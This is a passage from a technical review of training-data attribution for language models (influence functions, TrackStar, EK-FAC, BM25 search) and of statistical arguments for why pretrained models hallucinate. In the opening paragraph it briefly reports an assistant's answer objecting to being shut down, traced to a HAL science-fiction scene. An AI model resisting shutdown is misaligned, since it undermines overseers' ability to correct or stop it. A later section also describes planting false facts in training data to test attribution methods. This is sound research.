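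Computing the gradients of the training passages is still expensive. Grosse and colleagues estimate that doing so for a whole pretraining corpus would cost millions of dollars, as much as pretraining itself, and the program would have to repeat this for every query. One of the two remedies they tried was to use a variant of BM25 to choose 10,000 candidate passages for each query, but this misses influential passages that share few words with the answer. For example, when an assistant's answer objected to being shut down, one highly influential passage was a science fiction scene in which the computer Hal pleads with the crew to stay, which had little wording in common with the answer.

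The other remedy was to hold compressed gradients for hundreds of queries in memory and calculate each training gradient once for all of them. This suits a research project better than a public tool, where questions arrive one at a time. Even with both remedies, the team searched only a fraction of the corpus and probably missed passages more influential than those it found.

They found that the compression caused negligible error. But *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) found that the compression and random projection gave different rankings, with rank correlations of only 0.20 to 0.75. Removing the eigenvalue correction hardly changed the ranking, with correlations of at least 0.97. The study tested only 16 pairs of queries for each of four grammatical patterns, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

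*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) describes a way to estimate influence without computing gradients for the training examples. The method trains one copy of the model to unlearn the answer and another to learn it more strongly, then measures how the loss on each training example changes. It assumes that an example affects an answer about as much as the answer would affect the example. Each new query would still require computing the loss on every candidate passage.

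### Corrected and stored gradients: TrackStar

TrackStar, the method of Chang and colleagues, combines several of these ideas. It turns each passage and each query into a short list of numbers in four steps:

1. Calculate the gradient and divide each number in it by its typical size. The optimizer, the program that updates the parameters during training, has already estimated these sizes. This prevents a few parameters with large gradients from dominating the score.
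2. Project the result to 65,536 numbers.
3. Correct for curvature with a table that mixes two others, one calculated from the training passages and one from the queries. In the search of the full corpus, the queries' table had a weight of 0.99. The test queries used fixed templates such as "is located in the following country", and the mixture suppresses about 1,000 directions that such queries have in common. Passages that merely resemble the template then rank lower.
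4. Divide the list by its length, so that only its direction counts (unit normalisation).

The score is the dot product of the two lists and lies between −1 and 1.

Chang and colleagues tested the corrections by training the finished model for one more step on each of the ten top-ranked passages and measuring how much the probability of the target answer rose. With only the first two steps of the method, the average increase was 0.04 percentage points. Unit normalisation raised it to 1.95, and the mixed Hessian raised it to 2.11. Without normalisation, long, irrelevant passages often ranked near the top because their gradients were large. The test measures the effect of training on a passage once more, which may differ from the effect of leaving it out of training.

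Unit normalisation discards the size of each gradient, so the scores can be used to rank passages but not to estimate how much less likely "Warsaw" would be if one of them were removed from the training data. The mixed Hessian needs a set of similar queries, so it suits a benchmark better than a user's single question.

TrackStar stores every projected gradient once and reuses it for all later queries. For the model with 8 billion parameters and its 365 million passages, the index took up 87 terabytes, or about 540 bytes per token, compared with seven for infini-gram's text index. Results were still improving with longer projected gradients when the researchers ran out of memory. At the same rate per token, an index for the 5.9 trillion pretraining tokens of Olmo 3 would take up about 3.2 petabytes. Developers would also have to rebuild a gradient index for each new version of the model,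 because it depends on the model's parameters, whereas a text index works for any model trained on the same corpus. *LoRIF* (2026) also describes storing or recalculating the gradients as a bottleneck separate from the Hessian.

### What the formula measures in a neural network

The derivation assumes that the loss has a single lowest point, that it curves upwards in every direction there (a positive-definite Hessian), and that training has reached that point. The three-number model meets all three conditions, but neural networks usually meet none of them.

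A large network can often reach the same loss with many settings of its parameters, so the loss is flat in some directions. The curvature in those directions is zero, so the formula would divide by zero. In other directions the loss may curve downwards, which reverses the sign of the predicted shift. Developers also stop training before the loss reaches its minimum, to save money or to avoid fitting the training data too closely. The gradient of the average loss is then not zero, although the first step of the derivation assumes it is.

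In practice, researchers fix the formula by replacing the Hessian with a related table, the Gauss–Newton matrix, which never has negative curvature. They also add a small constant, called the damping term, to the curvature in every direction so that it is never zero. EK-FAC approximates the formula with both changes.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, found that the repaired formula no longer estimates the effect of leave-one-out retraining. It estimates what would happen to the finished model if someone changed its parameters to minimise

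average change in its predictions on the training data − ε × loss on the example + (damping / 2) × squared distance from the current parameters

With ε set to 1/n, this pushes the model away from one example while keeping its other predictions and its parameters near their current values. Bae and colleagues call the solution the proximal Bregman response function. *Steering by Influence* (2026) goes further, describing the repaired formula as the exact influence on this quantity rather than an approximation of the original one.

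Bae and colleagues tested the formula on five networks that classify handwritten digits, removing 20 random training examples one at a time. Its predictions had correlations of −0.55 to 0.45 with the results of retraining from scratch, and −0.28 to 0.51 with the results of retraining from the finished parameters. Their correlations with the proximal Bregman response function were 0.81 to 0.99. Most of the mismatch with retraining arose because the formula estimates something other than the effect of retraining, and numerical approximations contributed little. The same was true of a small two-layer language model, where the largest contribution came from stopping training before the loss reached its minimum.

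Koh and Liang had reported that influence estimates matched retraining much better, with a correlation of 0.86, for a network that had not reached a minimum. But their network had only 2,616 parameters. They also retrained from the existing parameters and compared only the 100 images with the largest predicted influence. Random examples are a harder test because most have very little influence.

Bae and colleagues argue that the question influence functions do answer is good enough for tasks such as finding mislabelled examples. If the original training stopped early, retraining without an example also includes the effect of training for longer, which they regard as a nuisance. But the difference between the two questions matters to a user who wants to know whether the model would still have said "Warsaw" without a certain biography. An early document might have shaped how the model represents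 Curie, and a small change to the finished model might not reveal that. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit. They checked their estimates against the proximal Bregman response function but did not check how well that function reflects training, and they expect it to miss large reorganisations inside the network.

Wu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution for Large Language Models with Fitting Error Consideration*, try to correct for incomplete training in fine-tuned models. They average each example's influence score over several stages of fine-tuning and subtract its score in the original model. In tests, the method traced hallucinations to fine-tuning examples better than TracIn and TRAK. It requires access to the original model and to copies saved during fine-tuning.

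Another objection is to leave-one-out retraining itself, which gives each of a thousand near-copies of a biography almost no influence, even though the model may have learned a fact from them together. Pruthi and colleagues consider it an advantage of TracIn that it credits every copy for the training steps that used it. Adding up the copies' leave-one-out scores doesn't solve the problem, because the total may still be far smaller than the effect of removing all the copies. Bae and colleagues also found that the formula's error rises sharply as more examples are removed together. Sindlinger and colleagues note that even for a single example, the result of retraining is highly sensitive to random variation between training runs.

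### Following the whole training run

Some methods address these objections by following the training run, without assuming that it reached a minimum. A run is a series of updates, each calculated from the parameters before it. If an example had slightly less weight, the parameters would differ slightly after the step that used it, and every later update would enlarge, shrink or redirect that difference. TracIn adds up the immediate effects but leaves out how later updates change them. SOURCE (2024) and MAGIC (2025) are designed to include these later changes.

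Sindlinger and colleagues write that exact calculation and SOURCE could both agree more closely with leave-one-out retraining, but they left both methods out of their comparison because neither scales well to many queries. An exact calculation has to work back through the entire training run for each answer, whereas TrackStar only compares the query with a stored index. SOURCE reduces the work by approximating the training updates.

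A more accurate estimate of influence may still fail to find the documents from which a model learned a fact. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model on invented facts, so they knew which documents it had learned each fact from. In its standard form, SOURCE recovered at most about a third of these documents, but several other methods improved when the researchers calculated gradients from a different loss.

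## Do the documents found support the claim?

Influence methods often return documents that do not support the claim. In most experiments on this question, ordinary text search found supporting documents more reliably, although the documents from influence methods had a larger effect on the model's answers.

### A search of a whole training corpus

Chang and colleagues ran the largest of these tests. They searched all of C4, the public collection of English web text on which they had trained their model. They took 5,415 facts from a database built on Wikipedia and wrote each as a prompt with its correct answer, such as "Carleton College is located in the following country: USA". For each fact, they ranked the passages with TrackStar, BM25 and an embedding search called Gecko.

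Nobody had labelled which C4 passages state which facts, so Chang and colleagues used another language model, trained to detect entailment, and applied it to each passage three sentences at a time. They checked a sample of the results by hand and found 13 per cent false positives and 11 per cent false negatives. In just over half of these errors, the passage implied the fact without strictly entailing it.

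They measured support by mean reciprocal rank. Each fact's score is 1 divided by the position of the first supporting passage in the list, so it is 1 for first place, 0.5 for second and 0.1 for tenth, and these scores are averaged across facts. They measured influence as they did when testing TrackStar's corrections, by the average increase in the probability of the correct answer after one more training step on a top-ten passage.

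| Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in probability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 84.5% | 0.83 |
| Embedding search (Gecko) | 0.636 | 82.6% | 0.54 |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | 2.11 |

A reader who opened ten passages from BM25 would find a supporting one for about five facts in six. With TrackStar it would be about one in two, yet its passages moved the model's prediction two and a half times as much. (The BM25 figures don't carry over to OLMoTrace, which uses BM25 only to order its exact matches.)

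The influence measure gives TrackStar some advantage, because TrackStar compares gradients at the model's final parameters and the test takes one training step from those same parameters. But a second experiment suggests that the gap is not just an artefact of this overlap. Chang and colleagues repeated the search on 19.6 million sentences from Wikipedia, in which an average of 2.5 sentences per fact are labelled as stating it. One training step on these labelled sentences raised the probability of the answer by 0.52 percentage points, less than the 0.90 points for the sentences TrackStar chose.

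The size of the collection greatly affects results in such tests. When Chang and colleagues gave TRAK only 300 wrong candidates per fact, as earlier studies had done, it reached a mean reciprocal rank of 0.401. The score fell to 0.001 when they used all 19.6 million sentences. They attribute this mostly to how TRAK calculates and corrects its gradients, and to its lack of unit normalisation.

Many of the passages that TrackStar found in C4 were related to the fact without stating it. For facts whose two names occur together in 100 to 1,000 passages, almost 40 per cent of its top ten passages supported the fact, and another 40 per cent contained at least part of one of the names. For the prompt "Disneyland is named after", the first passage stated that Gerlaw City is named after Robert Gerlaw. That passage could teach a model what kind of answer follows "is named after", but it has nothing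 to do with Walt Disney. A few passages were irrelevant. For a prompt about the city where Cadillac was formed, the first passage was an advertisement for a comics podcast.

The gap may be narrower in better models. In the Wikipedia test, TrackStar ranked supporting sentences higher as the models grew and as training went on. Chang and colleagues take this as a sign that more capable models rely more on texts that state the fact. Their largest model is small by current standards, so it is unclear how far this trend continues.

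### What lies behind a wrong answer

In these comparisons, the query always contained the correct answer, even when the model would have given a different one. But a user who doubts a claim has only the model's answer. Chang and colleagues therefore used TrackStar to trace the model's actual answers for the 1,592 facts it got wrong.

For 28.5 per cent of these answers, at least one passage in the top ten supported the model's answer. Many of the answers were not mistakes. The database listed Ricky Gervais as a comedian and the model called him an actor, but he is both. The database placed Victoria Park in Australia, while the model placed it in the United Kingdom, and the first passage described a Victoria Park in east London. That passage supports the model's answer well, but it would mislead a user who had asked about the Australian park. Other prompts had no sensible answer, such as one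 about which country a place called only "City" is in. The database listed Finland, the model answered "United States", and the first passage was about Many, a town in Louisiana.

Only 7.1 per cent of the passages that TrackStar returned for the wrong answers supported them. A much larger share were only partly related to the question. When asked for the language of "Présent", the model answered English instead of French, and one highly ranked passage was a website notice repeating that an entry was available only in English and a few other languages. Chang and colleagues conclude that wrong answers are often guesses based on partial information.

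The 7.1 per cent is far below the almost 40 per cent for moderately common true facts, so a list with no supporting passage might count slightly against an answer. It would be a weak warning because the wrong answers probably concern rarer facts on average, which have fewer supporting passages to find. Also, for almost half of the 5,415 true facts, the entailment model accepted none of TrackStar's top ten passages as support.

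### Training a model without the sentences

If a model learned a fact from the sentences that express it, removing those sentences from the training corpus should remove the fact from the model. Sindlinger and colleagues tested this with pairs of small GPT-2-style models, training one model in each pair on a full corpus and the other on the same corpus without the sentences about the tested facts. One pair used 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia, and the other used 5.6 billion tokens of Common Corpus, a collection of public domain and openly licensed text.

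The facts were relations between two entities, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. Sindlinger and colleagues treated every sentence that names both entities as carrying the fact. This is a loose test of support, since a sentence about a train leaving Warsaw for the south of Poland would pass. For entities with fewer than 30,000 mentions, they also removed sentences that name only one of the two. They counted a model as correct on a fact if it ranked the right answer above all the alternatives in each of three wordings.

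Removing the sentences changed the totals surprisingly little. Of the 3,221 facts whose entities occur together at least ten times in Wikipedia, the full model got 20.5 per cent right, and the filtered model scored 3.2 percentage points lower. Of the 601 such facts in Common Corpus, the full model got 18.8 per cent right, and the filtered model scored 3.7 points lower.

These small falls are the net result of larger losses and gains. The full Wikipedia model knew about 660 facts, and the filtered model failed on 261 of them, or roughly 40 per cent. Given the small net fall, the filtered model must have gained about 160 facts that the full model did not know. Sindlinger and colleagues explain such gains by the removal of competing answers. For example, with Warsaw largely gone from the corpus, the model was less likely to give it as the capital of the Czech Republic and could answer Prague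 instead. Some of the losses and gains are presumably ordinary variation between training runs, since the researchers trained each model only once.

They then tried three influence methods on the facts that only the full model got right, 261 for Wikipedia and 52 for Common Corpus. Each search covered 5 million sampled sentences plus those they had removed for the fact in question. At most 35 per cent of the top ten sentences named both entities for the Common Corpus model, and at most 26 per cent for the Wikipedia model. The ranking compared each sentence's influence on a true statement, such as "Paris is in France", with its influence on a false one, such as "Paris is in Germany". This required knowing the right answer beforehand, which a user checking a claim doesn't. For facts, though, ranking by influence on the true statement alone gave fairly similar results.

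In a closer analysis of the Wikipedia model, using an influence method close to EK-FAC, 66 per cent of the sentences ranked in the top ten named only one of the two entities and 19 per cent named both. About 22 per cent had no finite verb, such as the dateline "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these fragments to unit normalisation, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

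The influence methods may still have been right about the sentences that contain only one of the two names. The filter had removed many of those sentences too, so they may have helped the model learn the fact. But a sentence that mentions only Paris cannot show a reader that Paris is the capital of France.

### Invented facts and the effect of repetition

Yu and colleagues made up functions so that they could be sure which documents a model had learned each fact from. Each function always returns the same value, whatever number is put in, and each function and value has its own new token. For example, f7 always returns v7. They then fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters on documents about 50 such functions, in styles ranging from a tutorial to a page of software tests. They asked the model questions in a form that none of these documents contained, such as "The output of f7(67) is".

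The number of documents teaching each function ranged from 1 to 50. Each method was scored on recall, which for a function taught by 50 documents is the share of those 50 that appear in the top 50 results. TRAK's recall was 0.88 with one document per function and 0.07 with 50, where a random ranking would score 0.02. EK-FAC's recall fell from 0.70 to 0.45. BM25 scored 1.00 throughout, because each function's name occurs only in the documents about it.

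However, the decline may partly reflect how often the model saw each document. Yu and colleagues kept the number of training steps roughly constant, so when there was one document about each function, the model went through it 200 times, but when there were 50, it went through each only 4 times.

In another version, they added one distractor for each document. Each distractor had the same form as the question and gave the same value, but named a different function, as in "The output of g7(42) is v7". Influence methods mostly failed. TRAK's recall fell to almost zero regardless of the number of documents, and EK-FAC's averaged 0.06. BM25 never scored below 0.89, since the distractors do not contain the function name in the question.

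### Why the important words count for so little

Yu and colleagues call the problem dilution. Their documents averaged about 250 tokens, but only a few of those tokens give the value that the function returns. The standard methods average over the whole document, so those few tokens have little effect on its score. The usual loss makes this worse. If p is the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next, the usual loss, called cross-entropy, and the alternative that they propose are:

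cross-entropy = −ln p

negative log-odds = −ln (p / (1 − p))

As p rises, the first changes at a rate of −1/p and the second at a rate of −1/(p(1 − p)). The only difference is a factor of 1 − p, and the gradients differ by the same factor:

gradient of cross-entropy = (1 − p) × gradient of negative log-odds

If the model gives the next token a probability of 0.99, the two rates are −1.01 and −101, so cross-entropy keeps only a hundredth of the log-odds gradient. For a token with a probability of 0.5, it keeps half. A model that has learned the fact well predicts "v7" with near certainty in a document about f7. The token that states the fact then adds almost nothing to the document's score, while less predictable words keep most of their weight.

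The remedy is to calculate the gradients of the training documents from the negative log-odds and to score each document by only its ten highest-scoring tokens. In one model with distractors and 50 documents per function, plain gradient similarity had a recall of 0.01. Using the log-odds alone raised it to 0.35, using only the top ten tokens raised it to 0.30, and doing both raised it to 1.00. Averaged over all the tests, the combination raised the recall of six influence methods by 35 to 72 percentage points.

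It did not help standard TRAK, which stayed at 0.07. TRAK already starts from the log-odds, but then multiplies each document's score by a factor that brings it back towards cross-entropy. Dropping that factor made no difference with 50 documents per function. Compressing each gradient less, to about 127,000 numbers instead of 4,000, raised TRAK's recall at 50 documents to 0.51. Compression therefore seems to cause much of the steepest decline in the experiment, while dilution better explains the declines of the other methods. A version of TRAK that scores tokens separately did benefit from both changes, rising from 0.37 to 0.91.

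The remedy also worked less well on a second task, in which the documents taught invented rules for sorting objects. A rule might assign a suitcase to one of two queues based only on whether it has a red strap. With the remedy, EK-FAC's average recall rose from 0.19 to 0.55, while BM25 again scored 1.00.

The factor of 1 − p may also help explain the results of Chang and colleagues. If a model has already learned a fact, it gives a high probability to most of the words in a sentence stating that fact. The sentence then produces only a small gradient, so another training step on it changes the model little.

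### Better influence estimates still find other documents

Yu and colleagues found in tests on real facts that, even with a corrected loss, influential examples do not necessarily support a claim. They fine-tuned a model with 300 million parameters on about 1.56 million examples from Wikipedia sentences, then chose 50 facts that it had learned. For each method, they removed the 11,522 examples it ranked highest and trained the model again. They removed that number because the dataset labels 11,522 examples as stating one of the 50 facts.

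| Examples removed | Share of the supporting examples removed | Fall in accuracy on the 50 facts (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| All labelled as stating the facts | 100% | 9 |
| Chosen by BM25 | 76% | 15 |
| Chosen by EK-FAC with standard loss | 17% | 30 |
| Chosen by EK-FAC with both changes | 28% | 46 |

Removing every labelled example hardly affected the model's answers, but removing the examples chosen by the corrected EK-FAC roughly halved its accuracy from 86 per cent. Park and colleagues had seen the same pattern with TRAK and BM25 on this dataset. This test retrains the model, so it lacks the built-in advantage of the one-step measure used on C4.

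The examples EK-FAC selected also lowered accuracy by 14 points on other facts of the same kind. Yu and colleagues conclude that some of these examples teach the general pattern of an answer, such as what to say when asked for someone's place of birth. The model may also have seen many of the 50 facts in its original pretraining and needed the new examples mainly to learn how to give the answers, which would explain why it didn't need the sentences that state those facts.

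### An experiment with the opposite ranking

In *DATE-LM*, a set of tests for influence methods, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier experiments unfairly favoured text search because the supporting documents shared so many words with the question that BM25 could easily find them. They therefore planted false facts in the training data of three models. They chose 20 pairs of answers and, for each pair, replaced the first answer with the second in half of the examples that contained the first. For one pair, they changed "Italy" to "Canada", so one altered example gave Canada as the origin of the cheese caciocavallo. After fine-tuning, a model asked where Pietro Ferrero died also answered "Canada". The influence methods had to find the altered examples.

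On the largest model, with 8 billion parameters, BM25 placed 31.3 per cent of the altered examples in its top 50. Cosine similarity between gradients, which compares only their directions, placed 62.6 per cent in its top 50. The plain dot product of the gradients, another influence method, reached only 22.6 per cent, although it beat BM25 on the two smaller models. Comparing the model's internal representations of the texts, which needs no gradients, did about as well as cosine similarity, at 62.5 per cent. Cosine similarity's lead over BM25 was smaller by mean reciprocal rank, at 0.970 against 0.826.

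Jiao and colleagues ran the same methods on an older test with ordinary facts, and the ranking reversed. BM25 found 86.6 per cent of the supporting examples with the largest model, and cosine similarity found 25.7 per cent.

The two tests measure different relations, though. In the older test, the examples that count as correct state the fact. The altered examples in the new test share a false substitution with the model's answer, but they don't state what it claims. For example, a cheese coming from Canada does not entail that Ferrero died there. The new test therefore mainly measures influence, and cosine similarity did find what had caused the false answers. Jiao and colleagues retrained the largest model without the ten top-ranked examples for each altered answer. The model still gave the false answer 27.3 per cent of the time when the examples were ranked by BM25, but only 1.0 per cent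 when they were ranked by cosine similarity.

### Which experiment is closest to a user's question?

The table compares BM25 with one influence method in each experiment. The measures differ, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Experiment | What a method had to find | BM25 | Influence method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues, C4 | Passages that state the fact | 0.687 | TrackStar: 0.338 |
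| Yu and colleagues, invented functions | Documents that state the value | 1.00 | EK-FAC: 0.59, or 1.00 with both changes |
| Yu and colleagues, with distractors | Documents that state the value | 0.96 | EK-FAC: 0.06, or 1.00 with both changes |
| Jiao and colleagues, ordinary facts | Examples that state the fact | 0.866 | Cosine similarity: 0.257 |
| Jiao and colleagues, planted substitutions | Examples with the same false substitution | 0.313 | Cosine similarity: 0.626 |

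Word overlap explains most of the disagreement. BM25 does well when the right documents name the subject of the question, but loses its advantage when they share little more than the answer. Repetition and distractors explain why influence methods do badly even when a reader can easily see the evidence. When many documents state the same fact, the model predicts the crucial words confidently, so the standard loss gives those words little weight. Distractors resemble the question so closely that their gradients are also similar to the question's, and the short ones that Yu and colleagues used had few other words to reduce that similarity.

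The C4 search comes closest to what a user does when checking an answer, because it covered all of the model's training data and used real facts, with whatever repetition and distraction the web contains. The word overlap that Jiao and colleagues removed is an advantage for this purpose rather than a bias, because a claim about Marie Curie contains her name and a page that supports it usually does too. Planted substitutions are closer to the task of a developer who already knows that an answer is false and wants to find its cause. On this evidence, a user looking for support should start with a text search and use influence only to investigate why the model answered as it did.

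The C4 test was still easier than most real questions. Each query was a single short statement, whereas an assistant's answer may contain many claims over several paragraphs. Each query also contained the correct answer, so the search was for passages that supported a true statement. The 1,592 wrong answers are more like doubtful claims, but Chang and colleagues report only TrackStar's results for them, so we don't know how often a text search would find a passage that supports a false answer.

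## Why does pretraining produce claims the data does not support?

When Chang and colleagues traced their model's wrong answers, most of the passages they found were at best partly related to the question. A model can give wrong answers even if every document in its training corpus is true. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) gives a statistical argument for this, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends it. Both papers use "hallucination" to mean a plausible falsehood, and the argument concerns the model before post-training.

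### Facts that follow no pattern

A model can work out facts that follow from a rule it has learned. If it has learned to compare numbers, it can tell that 572 is less than 120,523 even if no training document compares the two. But it cannot work out one person's birthday from other people's, because birthdays follow no rule. Kalai and Vempala call such facts arbitrary. Their example is a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday because of its good reviews. For every true sentence of this kind, a great many false ones sound just as plausible.

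A language model uses the same probabilities to predict text and to write it. After "tuna", "sandwich" is a good prediction, and it would be a useful suggestion on a phone keyboard. But a model that writes whole sentences by choosing likely words will sometimes write that someone ate a tuna sandwich when they didn't.

### Estimating what the corpus leaves out

Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 examples that each state someone's birthday. In 200 of them, that person's birthday appears nowhere else in the corpus. The other 800 repeat the birthdays of 100 famous people. How likely is the next example from the same sources to state a birthday that isn't in the corpus?

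Alan Turing devised a simple estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. Take one of the 1,000 examples out at random and treat it as the new one. The other 999 lack its birthday only if it is one of the 200, so the chance is 200 in 1,000. In general:

probability of unseen facts ≈ number of facts that appear exactly once / number of training examples

The right-hand side is the singleton rate, here 0.2. Kalai and Vempala call facts that appear only once "monofacts". The error of the estimate shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of examples.

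The formula divides by the number of examples, not the number of people. Two thirds of the 300 people in this corpus appear exactly once, but the singleton rate is only 0.2 because most birthday statements are about famous people.

Even a corpus drawn from much of the web contains facts that appear only once. Kalai and Vempala explain that developers deliberately remove duplicates, and that minutes of public meetings and similar posts hold many unremarkable facts that nobody repeats. In many kinds of data, the share of items that appear exactly once also stays about the same as the collection grows, so a larger corpus covers more facts but also contains more that it states only once.

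### Why a good predictor spreads its probability over false statements

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 per cent of the days for which they forecast a 30 per cent chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala apply this idea to whole statements. A model is calibrated if, for every group of statements to which it gives the same probability, that probability equals the average frequency of those statements in real text.

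Suppose one in 10,000 birthday statements in real text is about a woman called Ann Bell, but the corpus contains none of them. The corpus then gives no evidence for one date over another. If the model predicts as well as it can, it gives the 365 possible statements a total probability of 1 in 10,000, or 1 in 3,650,000 each. Real text contains only the statement with the true date, but the model is calibrated because its total for the group matches the group's frequency in real text. Yet when it writes a sentence about Ann Bell's birthday, it will be wrong 364 times out of 365.

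The same holds for everyone whose birthday is not in the corpus. By the Good–Turing estimate, statements about these people make up 20 per cent of new birthday statements, so a calibrated model assigns them about 20 per cent of its probability. Nearly all of that probability (0.2 × 364/365, or 19.9 per cent of the total) is on wrong dates.

A model could avoid these errors by only repeating statements from its training corpus. But it would then assign zero probability to a fifth of new birthday statements, making its loss on them infinite. Pretraining discourages such strict repetition because models usually train on most passages only once or a few times, so the loss mostly reflects how well they predict text that is new to them.

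### The bound of Kalai and Vempala

Kalai and Vempala turn this reasoning into a lower bound, which holds for any training method. With a probability of at least 1 − δ,

hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 3r/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ) / n)

The terms are:

- Hallucination rate: the probability that a statement of this kind is false when the model writes freely, without a question.
- Singleton rate: the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by n.
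- Miscalibration: half the sum, over all statements, of the gap between the model's probability for the statement and the average real frequency in its group. It is 0 for a calibrated model and at most 1. (In practice each group covers a range of similar probabilities.)
- r: the number of true statements of this kind divided by the number of plausible false ones.
- n: the number of training examples.
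- δ: the chance that the bound fails, for instance 0.01.

The proof assumes that the examples are independent draws from one unchanging source, and that each contains at most one fact and no falsehoods. It also assumes that, after training, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true.

For the 1,000 birthday examples and a perfectly calibrated model, the leading terms give a hallucination rate of at least 0.2 − 0, or 20 per cent. But the last two terms are large here. With δ at 0.01, the square root is 0.196, which nearly cancels the 20 per cent. There are only 364 false birthdays for each true one, so 3r/δ is 0.82 and the bound falls below zero. At this size, 20 per cent is a good estimate but not a guarantee. The bound is more useful for large corpora and facts with vastly more false alternatives, such as the lunches. With a million examples and a negligible r, the guaranteed minimum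 would be 19.4 per cent.

Miscalibration can lower the bound to zero. If a model never mentions a birthday it has not seen and moves that 20 per cent of probability to the famous people, its miscalibration is 0.2 and the bound becomes 0.2 − 0.2 = 0. The model makes no false statements, but it is a worse predictor because it overstates how often people write about the famous.

The minimum rate of invention differs between kinds of fact. If half of all posts about lunches describe one that no other post mentions, a calibrated model can be expected to invent about half the lunches it writes about. But publishers, libraries and authors list the same book or article in many places, so few titles appear only once, and Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to invent references. Models still invented them, and Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited capacity may be one cause. Morris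 and colleagues found a limit on how much a model can memorise, which makes this explanation plausible.

### From judging statements to generating them

Birthdays violate one of the assumptions, that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, because once the corpus gives a person's birthday, the other 364 dates are certainly wrong. Kalai and Vempala allow for this with a looser version of the bound. Kalai and colleagues address it more directly in the 2025 paper by treating each person's birthday as a separate question and allowing the model to answer "I don't know".

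Their main result links two tasks. One is generating statements, and the other is deciding whether a given statement is valid. In the second task, which they call Is-It-Valid, half of the test statements are true ones drawn from the training distribution, and the other half are errors picked at random from all plausible errors. Any language model can serve as the judge. It accepts a statement if it gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors, and otherwise rejects it. In the version without questions, the result is

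rate of generated errors ≥ 2 × rate of misjudged statements − V/E − c

V is the number of valid statements, and c is a simple measure of miscalibration, the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and their share of real text.

The proof is short. A judge can make two kinds of mistake:

1. It accepts an error. Each error makes up 1/(2E) of the test, because errors are half of the test and all E are equally likely. But the model accepted it, so it generates that error with a probability above 1/E, which is more than twice as much. The model's rate of generating these errors is therefore at least twice the rate of this mistake.
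2. It rejects a true statement. True statements are half of the test, so twice the rate of this mistake is the share of real text that falls below the threshold. Apart from the difference c, the model gives the same total probability to everything below the threshold. The valid statements there can take up at most V/E of it, since there are at most V of them and each gets 1/E or less. The rest goes to errors.

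A judge can do no better than chance on a person whose birthday is missing from the corpus, because the right date looks no different from a wrong one. If such people account for 20 per cent of birthday statements, the judge gets about 10 per cent of the test wrong because of them. Doubling that gives about 20 per cent, the same as their share of the statements.

The full version for arbitrary facts includes questions and "I don't know". With a probability of at least 99 per cent,

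rate of generated errors ≥ singleton rate − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln n)/√n − c

Here E is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. With 1,000 examples, this bound does not guarantee any errors either. With 100 million examples, a singleton rate of 0.2 and c = 0, it guarantees an error rate of at least 18 per cent. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model that memorises the birthdays it has seen and picks a date at random for everyone else. Its error rate is no higher than about 20 per cent, so the bound could not be much higher.

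The link to judging also covers errors that have nothing to do with rare facts. Trigram models predict each word from only the two words before it. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", such a model uses only "out of", which doesn't indicate whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. It must be wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on. Kalai and colleagues give a similar explanation for a mistake by DeepSeek-V3. Asked how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The model processes tokens such as "D" and "EEP" instead of letters, whereas a related model that spells the word out step by step gets the count right.

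### Tests with small models

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested how singletons relate to hallucination by building datasets in which they controlled how often each fact appeared. They first trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 statements about films. Each statement listed an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. Each model then generated another 10,000 statements.

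As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100 per cent, the hallucination rate rose almost linearly from about 0 to 50 per cent. The bound allows a hallucination rate below 100 per cent because miscalibration rose too. Miao and Kearns tried to turn the bound into an exact formula, but the coefficients changed with the model and the data, so they claim only that the singleton rate, hallucination rate and miscalibration move together as the theory suggests.

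They then fine-tuned two sizes each of T5 and GPT-2 on 10,000 invented biographies. These four models are small and old, but they use the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Datasets with fewer singletons again led to fewer hallucinations.

The test of miscalibration was more surprising. In the last stage of training the smaller T5 model, Miao and Kearns repeated 5 per cent of the examples ten times. This made the model overconfident about those examples, and its hallucination rate fell by roughly 40 per cent. Its accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same, while the accuracy of a model trained without the repetition kept improving slowly. With GPT-2, the same late repetition increased hallucination, and only repetition at the start reduced it, by 8 to 10 per cent. The bound does not predict this difference. It implies that a model with few hallucinations must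 have few singletons or high miscalibration, but not that every kind of miscalibration reduces hallucination.

These experiments used short, structured facts and fine-tuning, so they do not establish how large the effect is when a modern model is pretrained. Miao and Kearns warn that repeating facts may also lead a model to bring them up where they do not belong.

### Does the argument depend on calibration?

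One objection is that nobody has shown that pretrained models are calibrated in the required sense. Kalai and Vempala concede that calibration over whole statements may be impossible to measure, because a fact can be worded in so many ways. The usual evidence for calibration is an OpenAI chart showing that GPT-4's probabilities matched its accuracy well on a multiple-choice test before reinforcement learning and less well afterwards. But choosing between four given answers is much easier than writing freely.

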